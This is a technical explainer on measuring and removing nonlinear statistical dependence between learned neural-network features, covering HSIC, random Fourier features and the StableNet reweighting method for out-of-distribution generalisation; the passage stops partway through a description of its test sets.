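# Nonlinear statistical independence of learned features under distribution shift

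## How do independent features differ from uncorrelated ones, and why might it matter under shift?

A neural network that classifies images usually works in two stages. An encoder turns the image into a list of numbers, and one or more final layers turn that list into a label. Each number is a feature, and the whole list is the representation. The network learns these features during training, and many of them carry information about one another. Researchers who study the statistical independence of features ask how to measure and remove this overlap, and whether removing it makes a predictor more reliable on data unlike its training data.

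Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the network to minimise its average loss on the training examples, where the loss is a numerical penalty for wrong answers. ERM tends to work well when the network is later used on data from the same distribution as the training data. Any difference between the two distributions is called a distribution shift, and it can make a network with excellent training results fail badly.

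### A classifier that learns water

*Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with photographs of dogs, most of them in water. In an invented example, suppose a training set holds 500 dogs and 500 cats, with 450 of the dogs in water and 450 of the cats on land. A rule that answers "dog" whenever it detects water and "cat" otherwise is right 90% of the time. Water is a spurious feature, meaning it predicts the label in training only because it occurs together with the features that matter. If the proportions are reversed in the test data, the same rule is right 10% of the time.

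Real networks seldom rely on the background so completely. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on images in which most of the dogs were in water. They then mapped which parts of an image drove its predictions, and found that both the dog and the water did. Such a network is prone to error when a dog is on grass or a cat is in a pond.

In their diagnosis, water predicts the label "dog" because its visual features occur together with those of dogs. If that association between features is removed, water no longer predicts the label.

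### Kinds of shift

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization*, give the standard definition of the mildest case. Under covariate shift the inputs X change in distribution, but the relation of the label Y to the input does not:

P_test(X, Y) = P_test(X) · P_train(Y | X).

They also require the training and test distributions to have the same support, meaning that the same combinations of values can occur in both. In a simple model, they split the input into two parts, X = (S, V), and let the label depend only on S: Y = f(S) + noise, where the noise is independent of X. S and V may be related in any way.

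Let S be the shape of the animal and V the background. If dog owners stop going to the beach, only the relation between S and V changes. The correct label for any whole picture stays the same, so this is a covariate shift, but the relation between the label and the background alone changes. In the invented numbers, nine in ten pictures with water showed a dog before the reversal, and one in ten does after it. A predictor based on S remains accurate under this shift, while one that relies on V does not.

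A change in how a spurious feature correlates with the label can also violate the definition of covariate shift. Suppose a photograph is so blurred that the animal in the water could be either. In the training data the right answer is "dog" with probability 0.9, but after the correlation reverses, it is "dog" with probability 0.1 for the same image. The relation between label and input has changed, which researchers call concept shift. (Label shift is a change in how common the labels are.) Xu and colleagues prove their results only for covariate shift, but experiments often don't fit that category clearly. Zhang and colleagues illustrate their hardest experimental setting with an imagined case in which dogs are usually on grass and cats usually on sofas in training, and the other way round at test time. Whether this swap counts as covariate shift depends on how clearly the images show the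 animals.

### Zero covariance is not independence

The covariance of two features A and B is

Cov(A, B) = E[AB] − E[A]E[B],

where E is the average over the data. It is positive when the two tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. Decorrelation means making the covariance between features zero. Independence asks for much more, namely that the joint probability factorises for every pair of values:

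P(A = a, B = b) = P(A = a) · P(B = b).

Features A and B are independent if and only if f(A) and g(B) have zero covariance for every choice of bounded functions f and g. Being uncorrelated requires zero covariance only between A and B themselves, so it rules out only linear dependence.

Two features can be uncorrelated but still dependent. Let A take the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability, and let B = A². Then E[A] = 0 and E[AB] = E[A³] = 0, so the covariance is zero, even though A determines B completely. The joint distribution doesn't factorise, because A = 0 and B = 1 never occur together, while independence would give that combination a probability of 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. Squaring A reveals the dependence, since Cov(A², B) = Var(B) = 2/9.

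Neural networks compute such functions easily. A linear function of A does not help predict B, but two rectified linear units, the most common building block of modern networks, can output max(A, 0) and max(−A, 0), which sum to B for all three values of A. Decorrelation therefore prevents later layers from predicting one feature from another only if those layers are all linear. Kernel measures such as the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) test for dependence across a large family of nonlinear functions at once. Researchers often approximate HSIC with random cosine functions (random Fourier features).

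### Pairs and larger groups

Features can also be independent in every pair and still depend on one another as a group. For example, if bits X and Y record two fair coin tosses and Z is their exclusive-or (1 if they differ, 0 if they agree), then any two of the three bits are independent, because each of their four combinations has probability 1/4. But the three are dependent as a group, because any two of them determine the third. The combination (1, 1, 1) never occurs, although independence would give it probability 1/8. Mutual independence requires the joint distribution of all features to equal the product of their separate distributions, so these bits are pairwise independent but not mutually independent.

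Even linear dependence can be hard to see in pairwise correlations when it is spread over many features, because each covariance can be small without being zero. Zollikofer, Egressy and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Pairwise Correlations*, construct a case with n features of unit variance, where the first n − 1 are independent and the last is their sum divided by √(n − 1). With 101 features, the first 100 determine the last exactly, but its correlation with each of them is only 0.1, and the average correlation over all pairs is about 0.002.

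Uncorrelated features are also mutually independent if they are jointly Gaussian. A jointly Gaussian density is determined by its means and covariance matrix, and when the covariances are zero, it splits into a product with one factor per feature. It isn't enough for each feature to be Gaussian on its own. For example, if A is Gaussian with mean zero and B equals A or −A depending on the toss of a fair coin, then both are Gaussian and their covariance is zero, but they are dependent because they always have the same absolute value.

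### From factorial codes to covariance penalties

The goal of making learned features independent predates deep learning. In *Barlow Twins*, Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021) trace it to the neuroscientist Horace Barlow, who proposed in 1961 that the senses recode redundant input into a factorial code, whose components are statistically independent.

*Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization* (Schmidhuber, 1992) introduced a way to train neural networks to produce independent features. For each feature, a small predictor network is trained to predict its value from all the others, while the encoder is trained to make the predictors' errors as large as possible. If the encoder succeeds, no predictor does better than a constant prediction. Schmidhuber noted that independence is a stronger condition than the absence of correlation. He favoured nonlinear predictors because a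 linear one cannot detect an exclusive-or relation among three features.

Schmidhuber's experiments were tiny, with sixteen equally likely inputs and four binary features. One version of the procedure found a factorial code in one run out of ten, and another version, with a different input coding and more hidden units, did so in nine. *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)* (2019), his later account of the method, states that the supporting proof covers only binary codes. For real-valued features, unpredictability in this sense does not imply independence. If a point is chosen at random on a circle around the origin, the best guess for one coordinate given the other is still zero, although the two are dependent.

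Decorrelation reached supervised deep networks in its simpler, linear form, with the different aim of reducing overfitting, the gap between accuracy on training data and on held-out data. *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations* (Cogswell, Ahmed and colleagues, 2015) added a penalty to the training loss equal to half the sum of the squared covariances between different features. One of its tests also involved distribution shift. Each image showed two handwritten digits side by side, and in training a left digit from 0 to 4 always came with a right digit from 5 to 9. The test images did not have this link. Accuracy on the right digit was 96.75% with ordinary training, 97.39% with dropout (a standard remedy that switches off random features during training) and 97.99% with the penalty alone. On the left digit, which the bias affected less, the penalty raised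 accuracy from 97.94% to 98.74%. The larger gain on the right digit fits the idea that the penalty weakened the false association, but the two gains differ by less than half a percentage point, and reduced overfitting probably explains part of both.

Self-supervised learning, which trains encoders without labels, adopted decorrelation for another reason. Many of its methods train an encoder to produce similar features for two altered copies of the same image, which it can do by giving every image the same features. Hua, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning*, found a subtler failure, in which the features vary but all vary together. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, they fixed the variance of 128 features and got an average correlation of 0.99 and an accuracy of 70.85%. When they also removed the correlations, accuracy rose to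 84.41%. Barlow Twins and *VICReg* (2021) add correlation or covariance penalties directly to the loss.

None of those penalties addresses nonlinear dependence, and attempts to go further have had mixed results. Zollikofer and colleagues revived the idea of training an encoder against a predictor, applying it to self-supervised learning. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.39% with a one-layer predictor trained by gradient descent, and 86.69% with a three-layer predictor, which can detect nonlinear dependence. But the encoders trained against deeper predictors also learned more redundant features, so the lower accuracy may reflect the difficulty of this kind of training more than the value of independence. The test images also came from the same distribution as the training images.

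In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) pushed the whole representation towards a Gaussian distribution with equal variances and zero covariances. Features with a joint Gaussian distribution are independent if they are uncorrelated. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, showed that the trained features do not have this distribution. They also tested a stricter set of penalties on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in a hundred classes. Accuracy was 79.98% when the penalties included a term forcing the length of the representation to be independent of its direction, as this kind of Gaussian requires, and 81.00% without that term. This result concerns dependence between length and direction, not between individual features, but it suggests that some dependence in a representation can be useful.

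### The hypothesis

In its strongest form, the case for independence under shift is that if no feature carries information about any other, a predictor cannot use a spurious feature in place of a relevant one. In the model of Xu and colleagues, the label is f(S) plus noise. If V is independent of S, and the noise is independent of both, then V is also independent of the label, so giving V any weight in training has no benefit.

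A model can rely on a spurious feature even when that feature is uncorrelated with the one that determines the label. Let S take the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability, let the label be S², and let V be a spurious feature that equals S² in nearly all training examples. S and V are uncorrelated, but a linear final layer will put almost all its weight on V and none on S, because S has no linear relation to the label. If V becomes independent of S at test time but takes each value as often as before, the mean squared error rises to about 4/9, twice the error from always guessing the average label. If V had been independent of S in the training data, the layer would have given it no weight.

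The argument requires the label to depend on S alone, which can fail, as the blurred photograph shows. It also requires the encoder to keep relevant and spurious information in separate features, since making a feature that mixes dog and water independent of the others does not separate the two. The argument also doesn't identify which features are spurious, so Zhang and colleagues try to remove the dependence between all features, including relevant ones, and call this a conservative solution.

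Researchers have acted on the hypothesis either by reweighting the data or by changing the encoder so that its features depend less on one another. In the set of 1,000 photographs, giving a weight of 5 to each dog on land and each cat in water, and 5/9 to every other image, makes all four combinations equally common, so the animal and the background become independent. Zhang and colleagues learn such weights for the features of a deep network in a method called StableNet, but they aim only at independence between pairs and so leave exclusive-or relations untouched. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization via Partial Feature Decorrelation*, change the encoder instead. They use an auxiliary network to predict each feature from the rest, then train the encoder to reduce the correlation between those predictions and the actual features. They chose this approach partly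 because the number of sample weights grows with the training set, while the auxiliary network does not.

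## How is nonlinear dependence between features measured?

Both reweighting the data and changing the encoder require a measure of dependence that a computer can calculate and reduce. If features A and B are independent, no bounded functions f(A) and g(B) have any covariance, so one could search for the two functions with the largest covariance or correlation. On a finite sample, however, an unrestricted search always finds a correlation, even if the features are independent. For example, if 100 examples have 100 different values of A, some function f maps each value to the B of the same example, so f(A) correlates perfectly with B. A useful measure has to give such erratic functions less influence than smooth ones, and kernels are one way to do this.

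### Kernels and the cross-covariance operator

A kernel k(a, a′) scores how similar two values are. It must also equal the inner product of two lists, φ(a) and φ(a′), where φ turns a value into a possibly infinite list of numbers. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(a, a′) = exp(−(a − a′)² / 2σ²),

where the bandwidth σ sets how far apart two values can be and still count as similar. As Schrab (2025) explains in *A Practical Introduction to Kernel Discrepancies*, each kernel determines a unique space of functions, called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space. Every function in the space has a norm, or size. With a Gaussian kernel, functions that change quickly relative to σ have large norms, so a limit on the norm favours smooth functions.

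If φ(A) and ψ(B) were lists of ten numbers each, the covariances between their entries would form a 10 × 10 matrix. The cross-covariance operator C extends this matrix to infinite lists. For any f and g in the two function spaces, it satisfies

⟨f, C g⟩ = Cov(f(A), g(B)).

The largest singular value of C is therefore the largest covariance that any two functions of norm 1 can reach. Gretton, Herbrich and colleagues (2005), in *Kernel Methods for Measuring Independence*, introduced this quantity as the constrained covariance. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), from Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues (2005), in *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms*, is the sum of the squares of all the singular values, so it combines every direction of dependence and requires no search for the best functions. It also has a formula that uses only the kernels. If (A′, B′)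 is a second, independent draw from the same distribution, and l is the kernel for B, then

HSIC(A, B) = E[k(A, A′) l(B, B′)] + E[k(A, A′)] E[l(B, B′)] − 2 E[ E[k(A, A′) | A] · E[l(B, B′) | B] ].

HSIC is also the squared distance between the mean embedding of the joint distribution of A and B and the mean embedding of the product of their separate distributions. The mean embedding of a distribution is a function whose value at any point is the average kernel similarity between that point and a random draw from the distribution.

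A kernel is characteristic if no two distributions have the same mean embedding. When the kernels for two features are both characteristic, HSIC is zero if and only if the features are independent (Cribeiro-Ramallo, Kalinke and Szabó, 2026, *Minimax Lower Bounds of Kernel Discrepancy Estimation*). The Gaussian kernel is characteristic. With the linear kernel k(a, a′) = aa′, which is not characteristic, HSIC reduces to the squared covariance.

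### The estimator

Given n examples with feature values a₁, …, aₙ and b₁, …, bₙ, the usual estimate is

HSIC ≈ Tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)².

K is the n × n matrix whose entry k(aᵢ, aⱼ) measures how similar examples i and j are in feature A, and L is the corresponding matrix for feature B. The matrix H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ, where 1 is a column of ones, centres both matrices, so HKH is K with its row and column averages removed. The trace Tr, the sum of the diagonal entries, is then the sum over all i and j of the centred similarity in A times the centred similarity in B. The estimate is large when examples that are alike in A also tend to be alike in B.

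In the earlier example, A is −1, 0 or 1 and B = A². With σ = 1, two values have similarity 1 if they are equal, 0.607 if they differ by one and 0.135 if they differ by two. HSIC is about 0.0138.

That number is hard to interpret alone, because it depends on the kernels and on the scale of the features. Normalised HSIC divides it by the value each feature has with itself:

nHSIC(A, B) = HSIC(A, B) / √(HSIC(A, A) · HSIC(B, B)).

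The normalised Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) runs from 0 to 1. Researchers call it centred kernel alignment (CKA) when they use it to compare whole representations. *Rectified LpJEPA* (2026), a paper on self-supervised learning, computes it with a Gaussian kernel and averages it over all pairs of features to measure how far a representation is from pairwise independence.

For A and B = A², normalised HSIC is only 0.26, although A determines B. The values −1 and 1 are far apart in A but identical in B, so the two sets of similarities only partly agree. Normalised HSIC can therefore be low even when one feature is an exact function of the other. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, found a milder case when they compared a filter's outputs on small images and on rotated copies. After a nonlinear transformation that lost no information,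 the two sets of outputs still determined each other exactly, but Gaussian-kernel CKA fell from 1 to 0.86.

### More than two features

HSIC between pairs of features can't detect an exclusive-or relation among three bits. Pfister, Bühlmann and colleagues (2016), in *Kernel-based Tests for Joint Independence*, extended the criterion to d features. Their measure, dHSIC, is the squared distance between the embedding of the joint distribution of all d features and the embedding of the product of their d separate distributions. The kernel for whole examples is the product of the kernels for the individual features:

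dHSIC = E[∏ⱼ kⱼ(Xⱼ, X′ⱼ)] + ∏ⱼ E[kⱼ(Xⱼ, X′ⱼ)] − 2 E[ ∏ⱼ E[kⱼ(Xⱼ, X′ⱼ) | Xⱼ] ].

For the three exclusive-or bits, HSIC is zero for every pair, while dHSIC with σ = 1 is about 0.0076.

With three or more features, a characteristic kernel for each is generally not enough to guarantee that a value of zero means mutual independence, as *Kernel-based independence and mean independence tests for weakly dependent data* (2026) notes. Pfister and colleagues make the stricter assumption that the product kernel is characteristic. Gaussian kernels meet this condition.

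dHSIC can in principle detect any dependence among many features, but it can be extremely insensitive. Suppose nine bits are fair coin tosses and the tenth records whether their sum is odd. Any nine of the ten bits are mutually independent, but all ten together are not. dHSIC shrinks by a factor of about five with each bit added to this example, and for ten bits it is 9 × 10⁻⁸. It would take nearly a million examples for the random variation of the estimate to shrink to that size. The estimator also requires at least twice as many examples as features, or 4,096 examples for 2,048 features.

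### Random cosine functions

Kernel matrices become expensive as n grows, and random Fourier features avoid them. These are random functions of an input, not features that a network learns. Yao, Erichson and Lopes (2023), in *Error Estimation for Random Fourier Features*, derive them from Bochner's theorem. It implies that a continuous kernel that depends only on the difference a − a′, and equals 1 when the difference is zero, is an average of waves:

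k(a, a′) = E[cos(W(a − a′))],

where W is a random frequency whose distribution depends on the kernel. For the Gaussian kernel, W is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 1/σ.

The next step is to split the cosine into one factor for a and another for a′. Let U be a random phase, uniform between 0 and 2π, and let z(a) = √2 cos(Wa + U). The product rule for cosines gives

z(a) z(a′) = cos(W(a − a′)) + cos(W(a + a′) + 2U).

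The last term averages to zero over U, so E[z(a) z(a′)] = k(a, a′). Averaging the product z(a) z(a′) over s draws of the frequency and phase therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the kernel.

Now put the values of the s functions of feature A, each divided by √s, into an n × s matrix Z_A, and do the same for B with separately drawn functions. Then K ≈ Z_A Z_Aᵀ and L ≈ Z_B Z_Bᵀ, and

Tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)² ≈ ‖Z_Aᵀ H Z_B‖² / (n − 1)².

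The norm on the right is the Frobenius norm, whose square is the sum of the squared entries. Dividing the matrix inside it by n − 1 gives the s × s sample covariance matrix between the random functions of A and those of B. Estimating HSIC therefore means applying random cosines to each feature, computing ordinary covariances and adding up their squares.

With frequency 1 and phase 0 for both features, the functions in the running example are u = √2 cos(A) and v = √2 cos(B). Both equal 0.764 when A is −1 or 1, and 1.414 when A is 0. Their covariance is about 0.094, whereas the covariance of A and B is 0. Squaring 0.094 gives 0.0088, a one-draw estimate of the HSIC, whose true value is 0.0138. A single draw can also miss the dependence entirely. If the phase for A is π/2, u becomes −√2 sin(A), which has zero covariance with every function of A².

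Using more functions reduces this risk, but the computation grows with the square of their number. StableNet, the reweighting method of Zhang and colleagues, uses five per feature, which gives the estimate of k(a, a) a standard deviation of 0.32 around its true value of 1. Any fixed, finite set of functions also leaves some dependence undetected, so an optimiser can bring all their covariances to zero without making the features independent. Drawing new functions at every training step helps, because the expected squared covariance over random draws equals HSIC.

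There is little theoretical guidance on how many functions are enough. Li, Ton and colleagues (2018) report in *Towards a Unified Analysis of Random Fourier Features* that guarantees on the accuracy of the whole kernel matrix require a number proportional to n, which would save no computation. They show that kernel ridge regression, a standard prediction method, needs only about √n functions, times a logarithmic factor, to avoid losing accuracy, but measuring dependence is a different task. Yao and colleagues instead estimate the error for the data at hand by resampling the random functions with replacement and checking how much the recomputed approximation varies. About 50 repetitions are often enough.

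### Other measures of dependence

The table compares several measures on the same example. The costs are for one pair of features and n examples.

| Measure | Value for A and A² | What it can detect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance | 0 | Linear dependence | Proportional to n |
| HSIC, σ = 1 | 0.0138 (normalised: 0.26) | Any dependence, with characteristic kernels | n² |
| Kernel canonical correlation | 1 without a smoothness penalty | Any dependence, with suitable kernels | n³ if exact |
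| Distance correlation | 0.56 | Any dependence, if means are finite | n², or n log n with sorting |
| Mutual information | 0.92 bits | Any dependence | Density estimation or a trained network |
| Adversarial network | Depends on the network | Whatever the network learns to detect | Repeated training |

Kernel canonical correlation is the largest correlation, rather than covariance, between functions in the two kernel spaces. For a feature A and B = A², it reaches its maximum of 1 because f(A) = A² matches B exactly. But rescaling a function doesn't change its correlation, so the norm no longer limits the influence of erratic functions. With a Gaussian kernel and distinct feature values, the estimate is 1 for any data unless one adds a penalty on the norm, and the result then depends on the size of the penalty. Schlesinger and colleagues point out that even linear canonical correlations between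 whole representations are biased upward when the number of features approaches the number of examples.

Distance correlation compares the distances |a − a′| between pairs of examples in one feature with the distances between the same pairs in the other. Its unnormalised form, distance covariance, is equivalent to HSIC with a kernel built from distances, as *Nyström M-Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion* (2023) describes. Distance correlation needs no bandwidth, which removes an arbitrary choice but also the option of tuning the measure to finer patterns.

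Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. Unlike HSIC, it doesn't change when a feature is relabelled without losing information. But it is hard to estimate. If every example has its own value of a continuous feature, counting which values occur together makes any two features appear to determine each other. Schlesinger and colleagues had this problem even with discrete data. After they coarsened the outputs, randomly shuffled pairs still appeared to share 0.81 bits, compared with 7.32 for the true pairs, and finer precision raised the shuffled value.

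The Mutual Information Neural Estimator (MINE) trains a network T to maximise

E_joint[T(A, B)] − log E_shuffled[exp T(A, B)],

where the second average runs over pairs whose B comes from a different example. The maximum over all functions T is the mutual information, so a weak network gives too low a value. Small batches cause a further problem, which *Machine Learning the Entropy to Estimate Free Energy Differences without Sampling Transitions* (2025) describes: the gradient of the logarithm has a batch average in its denominator, which makes it biased. That study used large batches to limit the error. *Dual-Alignment Knowledge Retention for Continual Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) prefers HSIC because it has a closed formula, whereas MINE needs an extra network and often trains unstably.

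Adversarial measures also rely on a trained network. Schmidhuber's predictors can miss dependence between real-valued features, as in the circle example. A classifier trained to distinguish true pairs from shuffled ones can in principle detect any dependence, because the best possible classifier is at chance only if the features are independent. In practice, chance accuracy may just mean that the classifier is too small or has trained too little. The classifier also has to keep training as the encoder changes.

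### The cost of many features

Image encoders often have 2,048 features, which make 2,096,128 pairs. Checking every pair with HSIC takes time proportional to D²N² for D features and N examples (Mialon, Balestriero and LeCun, 2022, *Variance Covariance Regularization Enforces Pairwise Independence in Self-Supervised Representations*). For a batch of 256, the traces alone take about 1.4 × 10¹¹ multiplications. Mialon and colleagues assessed their representations with substitutes that need less computation.

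The total over all pairs is much cheaper than the separate values. If Mᵢ = HKᵢH is the centred kernel matrix for feature i, then

∑ᵢ≠ⱼ Tr(KᵢHKⱼH) = ‖∑ᵢ Mᵢ‖² − ∑ᵢ ‖Mᵢ‖².

This takes time proportional to DN², about a thousandth as much in the example, but it doesn't show which pairs are dependent. With five random functions per feature, computation grows in proportion to the batch size instead of its square, and one pair in a batch of 256 takes about 6,400 multiplications instead of 65,536. Testing whether random projections of the representation are Gaussian avoids comparing pairs.

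### The choice of bandwidth

HSIC can change greatly with the kernel width σ. For A and A², raising σ from 1 to 10 lowers normalised HSIC from 0.26 to 0.0025, because a very wide Gaussian kernel behaves almost like a linear one. As σ shrinks, the kernel matrices K and L both approach the identity matrix if no two examples have the same feature values, so the estimate of normalised HSIC approaches 1 even for independent features.

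Bochner's theorem shows which patterns a given bandwidth misses. With σ = 1, the random frequencies follow a standard Gaussian distribution, whose density at frequency 5 is about four millionths of its peak. Dependence that appears only through functions oscillating that fast therefore contributes almost nothing to HSIC, even though the kernel is characteristic.

A common rule, used by Mialon and colleagues, sets the kernel bandwidth σ to the median distance between examples. This rule can fail for features that are often exactly zero, such as the outputs of rectified linear units. If more than about 71% of a feature's values are zero, more than half of all pairs of examples have distance zero, so the median is zero. *Rectified LpJEPA* instead uses the standard deviation of the positive values. Schrab describes adaptive estimators that combine several kernels, so the result depends less on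 any one bandwidth.

### Small batches

The usual estimator is biased upward when features are independent. Its expected value is then

(1 − E[k(A, A′)]) · (1 − E[l(B, B′)]) / (n − 1),

where A′ and B′ come from a second example. If one shuffles B = A² so that it no longer depends on A, the estimate still averages 0.0021 in batches of 32, or 15% of the true HSIC before shuffling. In batches of 256 the average falls to 0.00025.

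*HIDE and Seek* (2025), a study of errors in language models, gives an unbiased alternative:

HSICᵤ = [Tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 · 1ᵀK̃L̃1 / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)).

K̃ and L̃ are the kernel matrices with their diagonals set to zero, which removes each example's similarity to itself. The formula needs at least four examples and can give negative values when the true value is near zero. Schlesinger and colleagues used it throughout their experiments because ordinary CKA can be too high in small samples, but normalising brings back some bias. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) separates the bias of the HSIC estimates from the bias added by multiplying them, taking a square root and dividing.

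For training, the gradient of a dependence measure matters more than its value. Li and Wu (2026), in *A stochastic gradient algorithm for non-separable optimization with convergence guarantee*, study losses that depend on all the training examples jointly. Computing such a loss on a batch changes the loss, so the gradient is generally biased. They propose storing outputs for the whole training set and refreshing only those in the current batch, which leaves some stored values outdated. The ordinary HSIC estimate has this bias, but the unbiased estimate largely avoids it. If the bandwidth is fixed and there is no normalisation, the unbiased batch estimate and its gradient, averaged over all possible batches, equal the unbiased estimate and gradient for the full training set.

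An unbiased estimator still has random error. In 2026, Cribeiro-Ramallo and colleagues proved that with n examples, no estimator of the square root of HSIC can have a worst-case error that shrinks faster than 1/√n, a rate that existing estimators reach. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many examples. Earlier work had established this limit for Gaussian kernels on ordinary numerical data, and the new proof extends it to much more general data and kernels.

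### Why a low value does not prove independence

An HSIC estimate near zero may reflect weak dependence, a poor bandwidth or too few examples. A permutation test helps to judge the estimate by shuffling the values of B many times, recomputing HSIC each time and checking whether the original value is unusually high. An unusually high value is evidence of dependence. Otherwise, the features may be independent, or the test may lack the power to detect their dependence.

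Testing every pair in a large representation makes this harder. If all 2,096,128 pairs were independent, a test at the usual 5% level would still flag about 105,000 of them. A standard correction divides the 5% by the number of pairs, which lowers the significance level to about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸. A permutation test would need about 42 million shuffles per pair to reach that level, and a test that strict would easily miss weak but real dependence.

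Training to minimise a dependence measure makes its value even less reliable as evidence. Weights or encoders that minimise HSIC on a batch partly fit that batch's random variation, so the value can be lower there than on new data. A fair check needs held-out examples and, with random Fourier features, newly drawn functions. An encoder can also bring HSIC to zero without learning anything useful, because a constant feature is independent of everything. Mialon and colleagues therefore keep a term in the loss that prevents each feature's variance from collapsing.

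## How can weighting the training examples make features independent?

Whether two features are independent depends on the data as well as the encoder. Weighting some examples more than others changes the dependence between the features without changing their values. Sample reweighting searches for weights that make the features independent, then trains the network on the weighted examples.

For features X₁, …, X_D, these weights produce mutual independence:

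w(x) = P(x₁) · P(x₂) ⋯ P(x_D) / P(x₁, …, x_D).

An example gets a large weight if its combination of values is rarer than it would be if the features were independent. For the invented set of 1,000 photographs, the formula gives the same weights as before, 5/9 for a dog in water (0.25 / 0.45) and 5 for a cat in water (0.25 / 0.05).

Two binary features have only four combinations to count, but ResNet-18 outputs 512 continuous features, and no training set is large enough to estimate their joint density directly. Earlier methods for linear models avoided estimating the joint density. *Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting* (2019) trains a classifier to distinguish the data from a copy in which each variable has been resampled separately, then derives the weights from the classifier's output. In *Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift*, Kuang, Xiong and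 colleagues (2020) search for weights that bring the covariances close to zero. Zhang and colleagues' StableNet also searches for weights, but it measures nonlinear dependence and works on features that a deep network is still learning.

### The algorithm

StableNet repeats these steps for every batch of training images:

1. The encoder computes the features of each image. StableNet adds a stored set of features from earlier batches.
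2. Random cosine functions transform each feature. Their frequencies correspond to a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1.
3. For every pair of features, StableNet computes the weighted covariances between the functions of one feature and the functions of the other. With five functions per feature, each pair has 25 covariances. The sum of their squares over all pairs is the total dependence.
4. With the encoder fixed, several steps of gradient descent adjust the weights of the current batch to reduce this total. The weights must be non-negative and average 1, and an extra penalty discourages large ones.
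5. With the weights fixed, the encoder and classifier take a training step on the weighted loss, ∑ᵢ wᵢ L(g(f(xᵢ)), yᵢ), where f is the encoder, g the classifier and L the usual classification loss.
6. StableNet updates the stored features and weights.

Once training ends, the weights have no further use, and the network classifies new images in the ordinary way.

The dependence measure affects only the weights. The encoder's loss has no term that penalises dependent features, so the features may remain as dependent as before in the unweighted data. The aim is to train a classifier that does not rely on water, because water and dogs are unrelated in the weighted data. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with methods that constrain the features themselves and so change what each one represents. They also tried variational autoencoders, networks that learn constrained features by compressing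 and reconstructing images, but none beat an ordinary ResNet-18 in any of their settings.

The weights can't remove all the dependence between ResNet-18's features. The 512 features form 130,816 pairs, which have about 3.3 million covariances between random functions. A batch of 128 images has only 128 adjustable weights, so they can reduce the total but generally can't bring every covariance to zero.

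### Stored features in place of the whole dataset

Ideally, StableNet would choose weights for all training images together, but that would require recomputing every image's features whenever the encoder changed. Weighting a single batch takes much less computation, but the batch may contain few or no examples of a rare combination.

As a compromise, StableNet keeps k stored groups, each the size of one batch. It appends them to the current batch when it optimises the weights, but only the current weights can change. Afterwards it updates each group:

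Z_stored ← α Z_stored + (1 − α) Z_batch,

and does the same for the stored weights. A group with α near 1 changes slowly and reflects many past batches, while one with a small α follows recent batches. Memory and computation now grow with k times the batch size, not with the size of the training set.

This update averages features from unrelated images. The seventh row of a stored group, for example, is a running average over whichever images came seventh in earlier batches. Averaging preserves the correlations between features but weakens nonlinear dependence, because averages of many independent examples are closer to jointly Gaussian. In the earlier example of A and B = A², with α = 0.9 and a stable encoder, the covariance of A² and B relative to the spread of both features falls to about 31% of its original value in the stored data. The stored data are therefore least informative about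 nonlinear dependence, which StableNet was meant to address in addition to the linear dependence that earlier methods handled.

Storing features still seems to help StableNet. On NICO, one of their image datasets, Zhang and colleagues found that results varied noticeably when StableNet used no stored features. Storing more features raised accuracy slightly and made the results much less variable.

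### A problem in the printed formula

If the weights average 1, the covariance of two functions u and v in the weighted data is

(1/n) ∑ᵢ wᵢuᵢvᵢ − ū_w · v̄_w,

where ū_w = (1/n) ∑ᵢ wᵢuᵢ and v̄_w is the corresponding average for v. Each product uᵢvᵢ carries its weight once, as in the formula of Kuang and colleagues. The formula that Zhang and colleagues print is different:

(1/(n − 1)) ∑ᵢ (wᵢuᵢ − ū_w)(wᵢvᵢ − v̄_w).

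Both factors contain wᵢ, so multiplying them out gives wᵢ²uᵢvᵢ. This is the ordinary covariance between the products wu and wv, not the covariance of u and v in the weighted data.

The difference is large in the set of 1,000 photographs. Let the animal feature be 1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and the background feature 1 for water and −1 for land. Without weights, their covariance is 0.8. The correct weights, 5 for the rare combinations and 5/9 for the common ones, reduce the weighted covariance to zero. The printed formula gives −2.22 for the same weights. The formula gives zero at weights of 2.5 and 5/6, where the true weighted covariance is still 0.5. With those weights, the rule "dog if there is water" is right on 75% of the weighted data, compared with 90% before weighting and 50% under independence.

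The printed formula also penalises weights simply for being unequal. If u and v are both constant, their covariance should be zero, but the formula gives the variance of the weights times the two constants. This affects StableNet too, because random cosines seldom average to zero. In the photograph example, minimising the square of the formula, averaged over all random cosines, leaves a true weighted covariance of about 0.54.

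This may be only a misprint. Zhang and colleagues credit the idea of learning weights to Kuang and colleagues, and may have used the standard formula in their experiments. If they used the printed formula, StableNet's weights only partially corrected the dependence, and the accuracy gains don't show what full independence would achieve.

### The test sets

Zhang and colleagues tested StableNet on four image collections whose images are grouped into domains, such as styles, sources or backgrounds. The test sets include images from domains absent from the training data.

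- PACS has seven classes, such as dog, guitar and house, in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches.
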